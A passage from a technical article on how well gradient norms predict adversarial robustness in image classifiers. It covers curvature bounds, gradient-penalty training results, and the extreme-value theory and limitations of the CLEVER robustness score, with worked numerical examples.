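2m / (G + √(G² − 2Cm)).

When the margin and the gradient norm are both 1, the first-order estimate of the distance is 1. If C is 0.4, the true distance is between 0.85 and 1.38. If C is 4, the lower limit falls to 0.5 and there is no upper limit.

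Now reduce the gradient norm to 0.1 and keep C at 4. The first-order estimate rises from 1 to 10, but the guaranteed distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.68. Even a gradient of exactly zero would guarantee only 0.71. Once the gradient is small, the curvature sets the guarantee, and shrinking the gradient further gains almost nothing. (A second-order version of the CLEVER score estimates the curvature from samples.)

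A ReLU network has no curvature within a linear piece, so the first-order estimate is exact if the whole ball of that radius lies in one piece. Any error comes from crossing into a piece with a different gradient. Because the gradient jumps at the crossing, no finite C holds there. The one-dimensional example in the first section has such a jump at 0.2, which is why its first-order estimate is 10 but its true distance is 0.308.

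*The Scissors Effect* (2026) offers some evidence of how quickly gradients change in practice by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly noisy copies of it. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with noise of about 1/255 of the pixel range, the average cosine similarity was about 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. For robust networks, it was between 0.98 and 1.00. The first-order estimate is therefore probably much more reliable for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

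### Adding the error to the bound

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound that includes the error of the linear approximation and does not require smoothness. In terms of the margin, let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which g can fall below its linear approximation, over all inputs and all changes of size up to ε. The decision at x₀ withstands every change smaller than ε if

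g(x₀) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇g(x₀)‖∗.

The linear part of the margin can fall by at most the right-hand side, and the error can remove at most ω(ε) more.

How much this improves on the Lipschitz bound depends on where one measures the error. In the one-dimensional example, the error at x₀ = 0 is zero up to ε = 0.2 and then grows as 9(ε − 0.2). This local error gives a safe radius of 0.308, which equals the true distance. But ω is the worst-case error over all inputs, including those right next to the kink, where the error is 9ε. That gives a safe radius of 0.11, the same as the Lipschitz bound.

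The bound also shows why small gradients can be misleading. Finlay and Oberman discuss the softmax temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax converts them to probabilities. Raising it shrinks the gradients of the probabilities, but it also shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and its rivals, so robustness does not improve. Even when the gap is large and the gradient is small, an adversarial example can exist nearby if ω is large. They warn that the loss of a ReLU network, for example, can rise rapidly after a very small change to the input, even where the local gradient is small. PGD may then fail to find that change, which makes the network look robust.

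To make networks robust, Finlay and Oberman added the squared dual norm of the loss gradient to the training objective. They approximated it by evaluating the loss at the image and again a short step h along the gradient direction:

((loss after the step − loss at the image) / h)².

This was faster than differentiating the gradient. The step has a finite length, so the penalty also depends on some of the error in the linear approximation.

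Their ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 with ReLUs and counted an answer as wrong if the correct class was not among the network's top five. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of them gradient-free, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. The stronger of two penalties raised the error on unaltered images from 6.9% to 10.3%. It reduced the error under ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 from 90% to 53%, but at 8/255 the error was still 96%. In the ℓ₂ norm, the average attack distance rose from 0.55 to 1.75. Training took 34 hours instead of 20. They did not train an ImageNet network on adversarial examples for comparison.

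For the ImageNet network with the stronger penalty, the Lipschitz constant gave an average safe distance of 0.26. The bound with ω, which includes the local gradient, gave 1.23, much closer to the attack distance of 1.75. Neither safe distance is certified, because Finlay and Oberman estimated both the Lipschitz constant and ω by fitting extreme-value distributions to sampled maxima. For one penalized CIFAR-10 network, the bound with ω put the error rate under ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 at no more than 19.4%, but attacks raised it to 24.9%. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate.

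### Near-parity with adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Earlier gradient penalties had not matched it on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close with a penalty computed only on natural, unaltered images. Their objective was

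0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖gradient of the loss‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The ℓ₁ norm is the dual of ℓ∞, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from the factor 1.2, the second term is the largest first-order increase in the loss that an ℓ∞ change of size ε can cause.

The network was a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that includes a gradient-free one. Robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, was as follows:

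| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the largest perturbation size, the gradient penalty reached 52% accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for adversarial training. Each training step with the penalty took about 63% as much computing time. At 1/255, the accuracy gap was less than half a percentage point, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training aimed at that smaller size might have done better.

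Two checks suggest that the robustness is real. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based components raised its success rate by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network were also less effective against the penalized network than examples made for the penalized network itself. If the penalty had merely hidden useful gradients, one would expect the transferred examples to be more effective.

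To first order, training on FGSM examples should have about the same effect as this penalty, since a single FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ₁ norm. In practice, FGSM training can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples of size 8/255 that classified 85% of unaltered images correctly and none under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a Swin Transformer, which at one point had 52% accuracy against FGSM and under 10% against 100 steps of PGD. Training with their gradient penalty did not collapse this way, probably because FGSM training only penalizes the loss at the end of one long step, and a network can lower that loss by bending the loss surface in between.

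### The role of smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the activation function explained much of why this penalty worked when earlier ones had produced disappointing results. Swin Transformers use GeLU, a smooth function shaped like ReLU without the corner. To isolate its effect, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or a similar function called SiLU, and briefly retrained each version. They then trained every version for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with either the penalty or adversarial training. AutoAttack again used ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

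| Activation | Penalty: no attack | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network failed to learn the objective at all and lost most of its accuracy on unaltered images, so it is not an example of a network with small gradients and poor robustness.

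Minimizing the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, and a ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The optimizer therefore gets no information about how the input gradient will jump when a hidden unit switches on or off. Finlay and Oberman still obtained useful robustness from ReLU networks. Their finite step may have helped, because the difference between two loss values includes the effect of any unit that switches between the two points. However, they also used different penalties and training settings, and nobody has isolated the cause.

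Too much smoothness can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply a family of smooth activations bends and trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU, a member of this family, has a value of 0.5, so it is smoother than the optimum. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties, for which the best value may differ.

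### What the penalty changes besides the norm

These experiments are good evidence that penalizing the gradient norm can make a network robust. They do not establish that the small norm at the data points is the reason, because the training also changed the network between and around those points. On 3,200 ImageNet validation images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the loss gradient's average ℓ₂ norm was 28.7 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and 0.31 for the penalized one. The largest second derivative of the loss fell much further, from an average of about a million to 0.79. By the curvature bound above, a small gradient guarantees much more robustness when the curvature is also small.

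Training can also use properties of the gradient other than its norm. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects, without penalizing the gradients' size. The model reached 35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Ranking networks by their gradient norms

Whether a measured norm can tell which of several finished networks is more robust is a separate matter. When the differences are large, it often can. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results allow a direct comparison, since they report both the average gradient norm of a margin-based loss and the average attack distance in ℓ₂:

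| Training | Average gradient norm | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Weaker gradient penalty | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Stronger gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared three pairs of public ImageNet networks. The gradients at data points had average ℓ₁ norms of 2,400 to 3,900 after ordinary training and 34 to 57 after adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all three ordinarily trained networks to zero, while the adversarially trained networks kept 35% to 60% accuracy.

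*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory behind the pattern. It analyzes a close variant of adversarial training for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the allowed input change shrinks at suitable rates, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, one that minimizes the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training also lowered the average ℓ₁ norm of the gradient. The theory explains why robust training produces small gradients, but a network can have small gradients for other reasons.

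The ranking is less reliable among networks with similar gradient norms. The penalized and adversarially trained Swin Transformers have the same average gradient norm, 0.31, yet their accuracies under AutoAttack differ by 4.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient grew from natural images towards attacked ones in both networks, but faster in the penalized one, whose curvature also rose sharply just outside the data points. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to the natural images. Training a network to have small gradients at particular points makes the gradients there a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

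In the largest comparison, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ranked 6,466 network designs, all trained in the same way, by the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and by accuracy under several attacks on CIFAR-10. The rankings agreed well for FGSM and for small changes under the other attacks. They agreed poorly for larger changes, especially under APGD, a stronger form of PGD with an adaptive step size. The linear approximation is less accurate at larger distances, but the networks may also have had little robustness left to rank. Even at 1/255, the best network had only 54% accuracy under APGD.

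No single number could match every ranking of networks by robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranked defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes and found that the order of some networks changed with the size. A high rank in one norm also did not imply a high rank in another.

Whether more robust networks have smaller gradients can depend on how the gradients are measured. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) found that adversarial training raised the average input gradient norm and left fewer samples with low norms, contrary to Lunk and colleagues' results. This may be because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, and higher confidence shrinks the loss gradient on correctly classified images.

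Small gradients did not guarantee robustness in the public ImageNet networks. Ten steps of PGD failed against the ordinary ResNet-50 on about 25 of 10,000 images. The average ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient was 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on all the images where PGD had failed, even though their small gradients suggested exceptional robustness. PGD had probably failed because the loss gradient was too small to follow.

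Something similar can happen to a whole network. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and receives a reward if it is right. They compared a six-layer network trained this way with an ordinary one:

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
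|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm of the loss | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy under PGD (ℓ₂ changes up to 7) | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy under APGD-T, part of AutoAttack | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Zou and colleagues attribute the large advantage under PGD to smaller gradients whose directions change erratically from step to step, a form of gradient masking. The advantage disappeared under the stronger attacks. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network also reduced the accuracy of the network with smaller gradients to 8%, so it still misclassified inputs near the data points. Comparing only gradient norms and PGD accuracy would have seemed to confirm that smaller gradients mean greater robustness.

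## Estimating the steepest slope near an input by random sampling: the CLEVER score

The robustness theorem requires the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input, but the largest norm among randomly sampled points can be smaller by an unknown amount. The CLEVER score therefore extrapolates from the sampled norms to estimate the maximum over the ball. It does this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in random samples.

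### Slopes between pairs of points

The method comes from global optimization, the search for the highest or lowest value of a function over a whole region. Many algorithms for this search use a Lipschitz constant to rule out parts of the region. Zhang (1995), in *Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation*, noted that finding this constant is itself a global optimization problem and proposed a statistical estimate. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, published the method for functions of one variable. It has four steps:

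1. Draw n random pairs of points and compute the slope |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y| for each pair.
2. Record the largest of the n slopes.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times to get a collection of maxima, one per batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the maxima. The fitted limit is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

The function f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why this can work. Its steepest slope is 2, and the slope between two points x and y is (x² − y²)/(x − y) = x + y. For two uniformly random points, the probability that x + y is within t of 2 is t²/2, for t up to 1. The probability that all n slopes in a batch are at most 2 − t is therefore

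(1 − t²/2)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n t²/2).

The right-hand side is a reverse Weibull curve whose upper limit is exactly 2. Fitting such a curve to enough batch maxima recovers the correct constant, even though no sampled slope reaches it.

Because the method needs only function values, engineers still use it for systems whose equations they do not know. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, apply it to the design of automatic controllers. They use only pairs of points within a chosen distance of each other, so steep and flat stretches between the points average out less. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests the same procedure for pairs drawn from recorded data.

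### From slopes to gradient norms

Weng and colleagues randomly sampled single points from the ball instead of pairs. At each point, they computed the dual norm of the margin's gradient by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a neural network.

Even in one dimension, sampled gradients get closer to the maximum than slopes between sampled pairs of points do. For f(x) = x², with points drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the derivative 2x is within t of its maximum, 2, with probability t/2. The largest of 1,000 derivatives falls short of 2 by 0.002 on average, and the largest of 1,000 pair slopes by about 0.04. The pair slopes fall further short because a slope is near 2 only when both points, rather than just one, are near 1.

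Gradients have a much larger advantage when the input has many coordinates. The slope between two random points measures the function's change along one random direction. For MNIST, this slope is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's Euclidean length. Taking the largest of many slopes makes up part of this shortfall, because some random directions align with the gradient better than others.

Weng and colleagues tested both versions on eight small networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the ℓ₂ norm, with a randomly chosen rival class, the average safe radius estimated from pair slopes was 6 to 29 times the average estimated from gradient norms. On all eight networks, the slope-based average also exceeded the average size of the adversarial perturbations that attacks found, so many of those radii cannot have been safe.

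### The extreme-value theorem

Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent random numbers from the same distribution, and let F(y) be the probability that one of them is at most y. All n are at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so this is the distribution of their maximum. As n grows, the maximum drifts towards the top of the range, and any limiting shape becomes visible only after shifting and rescaling. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the case where some shifts bₙ and positive scales aₙ give

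F(aₙy + bₙ)ⁿ → G(y),

for a limit G that does not put all its probability on a single value. In that case, G must belong to one of three families, whatever the original distribution was. Each family has a location a and a scale b > 0, and two of them also have a shape c > 0.

| Family | G(y) | Upper limit | Example of an original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−(y−a)/b)) | None | Normal, exponential |
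| Fréchet | exp(−((y−a)/b)^(−c)) for y > a, and 0 below | None | P(Y > y) = 1/y for y ≥ 1 |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a−y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 above | a | Uniform |

The theorem plays the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. It justifies fitting a particular kind of curve even when the distribution that produced the data is unknown.

### Why a bounded gradient suggests the reverse Weibull family

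If the margin function has a finite Lipschitz constant L on the ball, no sampled gradient norm exceeds L. The reverse Weibull family is the only extreme value family with an upper limit, so Weng et al. and Kazemi et al. fit it to the samples and use its location parameter as the estimate of L.

The link is easy to derive if the probability of landing close to the top follows a power law. Suppose that a random point has a gradient norm within t of L with probability (t/s)^c for small t. Then the maximum of n norms is at most L − t with probability

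(1 − (t/s)^c)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n(t/s)^c) = exp(−(t/b)^c), where b = s·n^(−1/c).

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with upper limit L and shape c. Increasing the batch size n reduces the scale b, which moves the maxima towards L, but leaves the limit and the shape unchanged. In the x² example, the shape is 2 for pair slopes and 1 for derivatives.

The shape parameter c can be very large in high dimensions. If the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball and falls off quadratically in every direction, the points with norms within t of the maximum fill a region with width proportional to √t and volume proportional to t^(d/2). The shape parameter is then d/2, or 392 for MNIST, and with n = 1,024 the factor n^(−1/c) is 0.98. If the power law held over the whole range of norms, the largest of 1,024 samples would be only about 2% closer to L than a typical single sample, and extrapolation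 would have to cover nearly all of the remaining distance.

A bounded gradient does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit. If the probability that a sampled gradient norm falls within t of its upper bound L shrinks like e^(−1/t) as t approaches 0, faster than any power of t, the maxima approach a Gumbel distribution instead. Kazemi and colleagues infer the reverse Weibull family directly from the bound, without addressing this case.

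ReLU networks, the kind that CLEVER's users most often want to measure, violate the theorem's conditions in another way. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. Each of the U hidden units switches on or off across a hyperplane, and U hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

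regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With two input coordinates and three units, the limit is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The gradient is constant within each region, so the distribution of its norm is a staircase. Deeper ReLU networks also consist of finitely many linear pieces.

If the steepest pieces fill a fraction v of the ball, the largest gradient norm in a batch of n points equals L with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. As n grows, this probability approaches 1, so the distribution of the batch maximum collapses to a single value and the theorem no longer applies. If v is 1%, almost every batch of 1,024 points reaches L, leaving nothing to extrapolate. If v is one in a billion, half a million points have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in the steepest pieces, and the fitted curve describes only the rest of the ball. The fit can still be useful between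 these extremes, where many tiny pieces with gradually increasing norms resemble a smooth distribution. So for ReLU networks, the reverse Weibull curve is an approximation that the theorem does not guarantee, and its quality depends on the network.

### Computing the score

For one input x₀ and one rival class, Weng and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Choose a p-norm, a radius R, a number of batches and a number of points per batch. Compute the margin g(x₀).
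2. For each batch, draw points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x₀, compute ‖∇g‖∗ at each point, and record the largest value.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima by maximum likelihood, which chooses the location, scale and shape that make those maxima most probable.
4. Divide the margin by the fitted location â, and cap the result at R. The score is min(g(x₀)/â, R).

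This is the targeted score, an estimate of how far the input can move in any direction without the classifier predicting that rival class. For the untargeted score, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose that the margin is 3 and that five batches have maxima of 4.3, 4.4, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.9. Five numbers are too few for a reliable fit of all three parameters, so let the shape be fixed at 2. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero then gives a condition on the distances uᵢ = a − yᵢ from the candidate limit a to the five maxima:

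2 · 5 · Σuᵢ / Σuᵢ² = Σ(1/uᵢ).

At a = 5.0, the distances are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and both sides are about 18.9. The fitted limit is therefore 5.0, slightly above the largest sampled norm of 4.9, and the score is 3/5.0 = 0.60.

The result depends on the shape, as repeating the fit with other values shows:

| Fixed shape c | Fitted limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
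| 4 | 5.3 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.47 |

With a shape of 1, the most likely limit is the largest observation. With a larger shape, the curve approaches its upper limit more gradually, so the same five numbers give a higher limit. The full algorithm also estimates the shape from the data, and any error in the shape causes an error in the limit.

The untargeted score also includes two other rivals. One has a margin of 4 and a fitted limit of 10, so its score is 0.40. The other has a margin of 12 and a fitted limit of 2, so its quotient is 6, which the cap reduces to 5 if R = 5. The untargeted score is the smallest of the three, 0.40. The rival with a margin of 4 has a lower score than the one with a margin of 3 because the classifier's preference over the former can fall twice as fast.

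### Settings and cost

Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and a radius of 5 throughout, so they computed 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. They computed targeted scores for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for 100 ImageNet images. Each image had three targets: a random class, the class with the lowest predicted probability, and the strongest rival. They computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images from each.

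The single radius has a different meaning in each norm. In ℓ∞, the largest possible change to a pixel is 1 on the paper's scale, so a cap of 5 never matters for a legal image. The algorithm's ball also contains many points that are not legal images. Steep slopes at those points can lower the score, even though an attacker restricted to legal images could not use them.

On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. Multiplying by the number of batches gives the cost of the full procedure:

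| Network | One batch | One image and target | 100 images, three targets each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 24 minutes | 5.0 days |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 42 minutes | 8.7 days |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 74 minutes | 15.5 days |

An untargeted ImageNet score takes far longer to compute because there are 999 rival classes. Running the targeted procedure separately for each would take 17 to 51 days per image on the same card.

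Computing time falls in proportion to the number of batches. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500, and 50 batches take between 2.4 and 7.4 minutes for one image and target. They recommend starting with a small number and doubling it until the score stops changing. In their experiments, the score kept changing as the number of batches grew only for an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, an activation function that is flat above a set value as well as below zero.

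A score can be stable without being accurate. Adding batches reduces the random error in the fitted parameters, but each batch still contains 1,024 points, so the maxima come from the same distribution. Only larger batches bring the maxima closer to L and improve the theorem's approximation, and this check varied only the number of batches.

### Testing the fit

Weng and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution function and the fraction of observed maxima at or below each value. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the data came from the fitted distribution. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a rejection of the fit.

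The 11 networks, two norms and three kinds of target made 66 combinations. The share of images for which the test did not reject the fit was 100% in 40 combinations. It was between 93.3% and 98.2% for the bounded-ReLU MNIST network and at least 98% for the other ten networks. Weng and colleagues concluded that the fitted location is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

The pass rates are higher than a correctly calibrated test would produce. Even if every set of maxima came from a reverse Weibull distribution, a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them by chance, so a pass rate of 100% suggests that the test is too lenient. This is probably because the standard p-value assumes a curve chosen before seeing the data. Here the three parameters are fitted to the same maxima that the test uses, which brings the curve closer to them.

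A simulation can correct for this. It draws many artificial sets of 500 maxima from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to each set, and records the gap D each time. The proportion of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one is a fairer p-value. Some of the fits that passed might fail this stricter test, but the very high pass rates show that the reverse Weibull curves are close to the data in most cases.

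### Why a good fit does not establish the upper limit

Even a fair test would say little about the upper limit, because quite different limits can produce almost the same distribution of maxima. Compare two reverse Weibull distributions:

| | Location (upper limit) | Scale | Shape | Score for a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Distribution B | 15 | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |

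Under both A and B, about 98% of batch maxima lie between 4.7 and 5.9, and the two cumulative curves never differ by more than about 0.02. With 500 maxima, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a curve fixed in advance only when the gap exceeds about 0.06, so it would usually fail to reject A on data from B. If B is correct and the fit returns A, the estimated radius is more than twice the one that the theorem supports. Maximum likelihood is more sensitive than this test and may still favour the right curve, but passing the test is not evidence that the fit found the right curve.

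The upper limit is hardest to estimate when the shape parameter c is large, which the calculation for a smooth peak suggests is common in high dimensions. As c grows, with the typical value and spread of the maxima held constant, the reverse Weibull distribution approaches the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. The data then contain almost no information about the limit.

A standard error for the fitted limit at least makes this uncertainty visible. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, used one to plan robot movements that should remain safe when a learned model is slightly wrong. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution to maxima of pair slopes and stop if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the fit. Otherwise they use

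L̂ = â + Φ⁻¹(ρ)·ξ,

where ξ is the standard error of the fitted limit â, ρ is the desired probability of overestimating L, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard errors. For ρ = 0.95, the number is 1.645. In the example above with a fitted limit of 5.0, a standard error of 0.3 would raise the estimate to 5.49 and reduce the score from 0.60 to 0.55.

CLEVER uses â without this correction. If the errors in â were symmetric around zero, CLEVER would underestimate L, and so overstate the radius, about half the time. Even with the correction, the result is not a certified bound. Knuth and colleagues note that the stated probability holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, because the extreme-value theorem applies only in that limit.

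No statistical refinement can remove the problem entirely. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that a finite sample cannot give an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, because the constant is the largest slope over the whole space, including between the samples. The data can support only a lower confidence bound, which the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability. *Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (2021) states that, for functions on a continuous domain, no general test of a proposed Lipschitz constant can offer guarantees from a finite sample.

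Extreme-value methods get past this barrier by assuming that gradient norms above the largest observed value continue the pattern of those just below it. This may be reasonable for a smooth function with one broad peak. But if every sample misses a small steep region, that region affects neither the maxima nor the fitted curve and test based on them.

### A second-order score

CLEVER samples the gradient at random points but does not use the gradient at x₀, which backpropagation gives exactly. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combines that gradient with an estimate of curvature. The resulting bound requires the margin function to have second derivatives, so it covers networks with smooth activations such as tanh but not ReLU networks.

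The safe radius is the guaranteed distance from the earlier discussion of the linear approximation, capped at R:

min( 2m / (G + √(G² + 2Cm)) , R ),

where m is the margin at x₀, G is the dual norm of its gradient there, and C limits the curvature. The limit C comes from the Hessian H(x), the matrix of second derivatives of the margin at x. It is the largest value in the ball of the Hessian's norm, defined as the greatest dual norm of H(x)u for any u of size 1. For any change δ that stays in the ball, the second-order term in Taylor's theorem is then at most ½C‖δ‖² in size, because

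|δᵀHδ| ≤ ‖Hδ‖∗‖δ‖ ≤ C‖δ‖².

The only unknown is C, which in the ℓ₂ norm is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian in the ball. Weng and colleagues compute the spectral norm at each sampled point by power iteration, record the maximum of each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima as before. Using the exact gradient removes one source of error, but underestimating C still overstates the radius. The maximum curvature is also no easier to infer from samples than the maximum gradient norm.

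If L and C are both known exactly, the second-order radius is larger than the first-order radius m/L precisely when

L > (G + √(G² + 2Cm))/2.

This follows from substituting r = m/L into m − Gr − ½Cr², the lowest margin that the curvature limit allows at distance r, and finding when the result is positive. Suppose G = 1, C = 4 and L = 3, with R large enough not to matter. At a margin of 1, the second-order radius is 0.50 and the first-order radius is 0.33. The two are equal at a margin of 3, and at a margin of 10 the second-order radius is smaller, 2.0 against 3.3. The second-order bound does better near the input because it uses the exact local slope. It does worse further away because its quadratic term allows the slope to steepen without limit, while L caps the slope.

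Weng and colleagues compared the scores on a seven-layer tanh network that classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They computed each score in the ℓ₂ norm, using 100 batches of 200 points. The table shows the average scores, the share of images for which each score was the larger, and how much larger it was on average for those images.

| Target class | First-order average | Second-order average | First-order larger | Second-order larger |
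|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival | 0.024 | 0.026 | 18% of images, by 77% | 82% of images, by 58% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 76% of images, by 55% | 24% of images, by 68% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 54% of images, by 47% | 46% of images, by 44% |

All six averages were below the average size of the adversarial examples an attack found for the same targets. The two scores had fairly close averages, but they often differed by half or more on individual images.

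The second-order score did best against the runner-up class, as expected, because that class has the smallest margin. But margins do not explain the whole pattern. The second-order score was the larger of the two scores more often for the least likely class than for a random class, even though the least likely class usually has a larger margin.

If L and C were exact, both radii would be safe, and one could use the larger. With estimates, this is risky because the larger score may come from either a better bound or a more serious underestimate of L or C, and one cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

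## Why random samples miss steep regions and what directed search adds

Random sampling detects a steep region only if at least one point lands in it. If the region fills a fraction p of the ball, all n points miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

With the settings that Weng and colleagues used, CLEVER draws 512,000 points for each image and rival class.

| Fraction of the ball that is steep | Chance that all 512,000 points miss it |
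|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 60% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 95% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.5% |

A 95% chance of at least one hit requires np to be about 3, so half a million points reliably detect only regions that fill at least six millionths of the ball. That resolution is fine in three dimensions, where a ball with a millionth of the volume has 1% of the full radius, but coarse in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where such a ball has 99.6% of the full radius.

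### Where the points land

Scaling the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a factor t multiplies its volume by tᵈ, in any norm. With d = 3,072, shrinking the radius by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, and half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of the radius. Nearly all uniform samples therefore lie close to the surface.

Weng and colleagues set R to 5. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that even one of the 512,000 sampled points lies within 4.95 of the image is about 1 in 50 million. Attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks found adversarial examples at average Euclidean distances of 0.16 to 0.29. So practically all of the sampled gradients come from points at least 17 times as far from the image as the average adversarial example.

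This is not a mistake in itself, since the theorem requires the steepest slope in the whole ball, including the outer shell. The distant points will make the score conservative if the network is flatter near its training images than elsewhere, as Novak and colleagues found on paths through MNIST digits, and too large if the network is steeper near those images. We cannot tell from the samples alone which case applies.

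A smaller R moves the shell inwards, but a random point in a Euclidean ball still typically has a component of only about R/√d along any fixed direction, or 0.018R for a CIFAR-10 image. Random sampling therefore almost always misses a steep region that begins some way out in one particular direction.

### A cliff that half a million points miss

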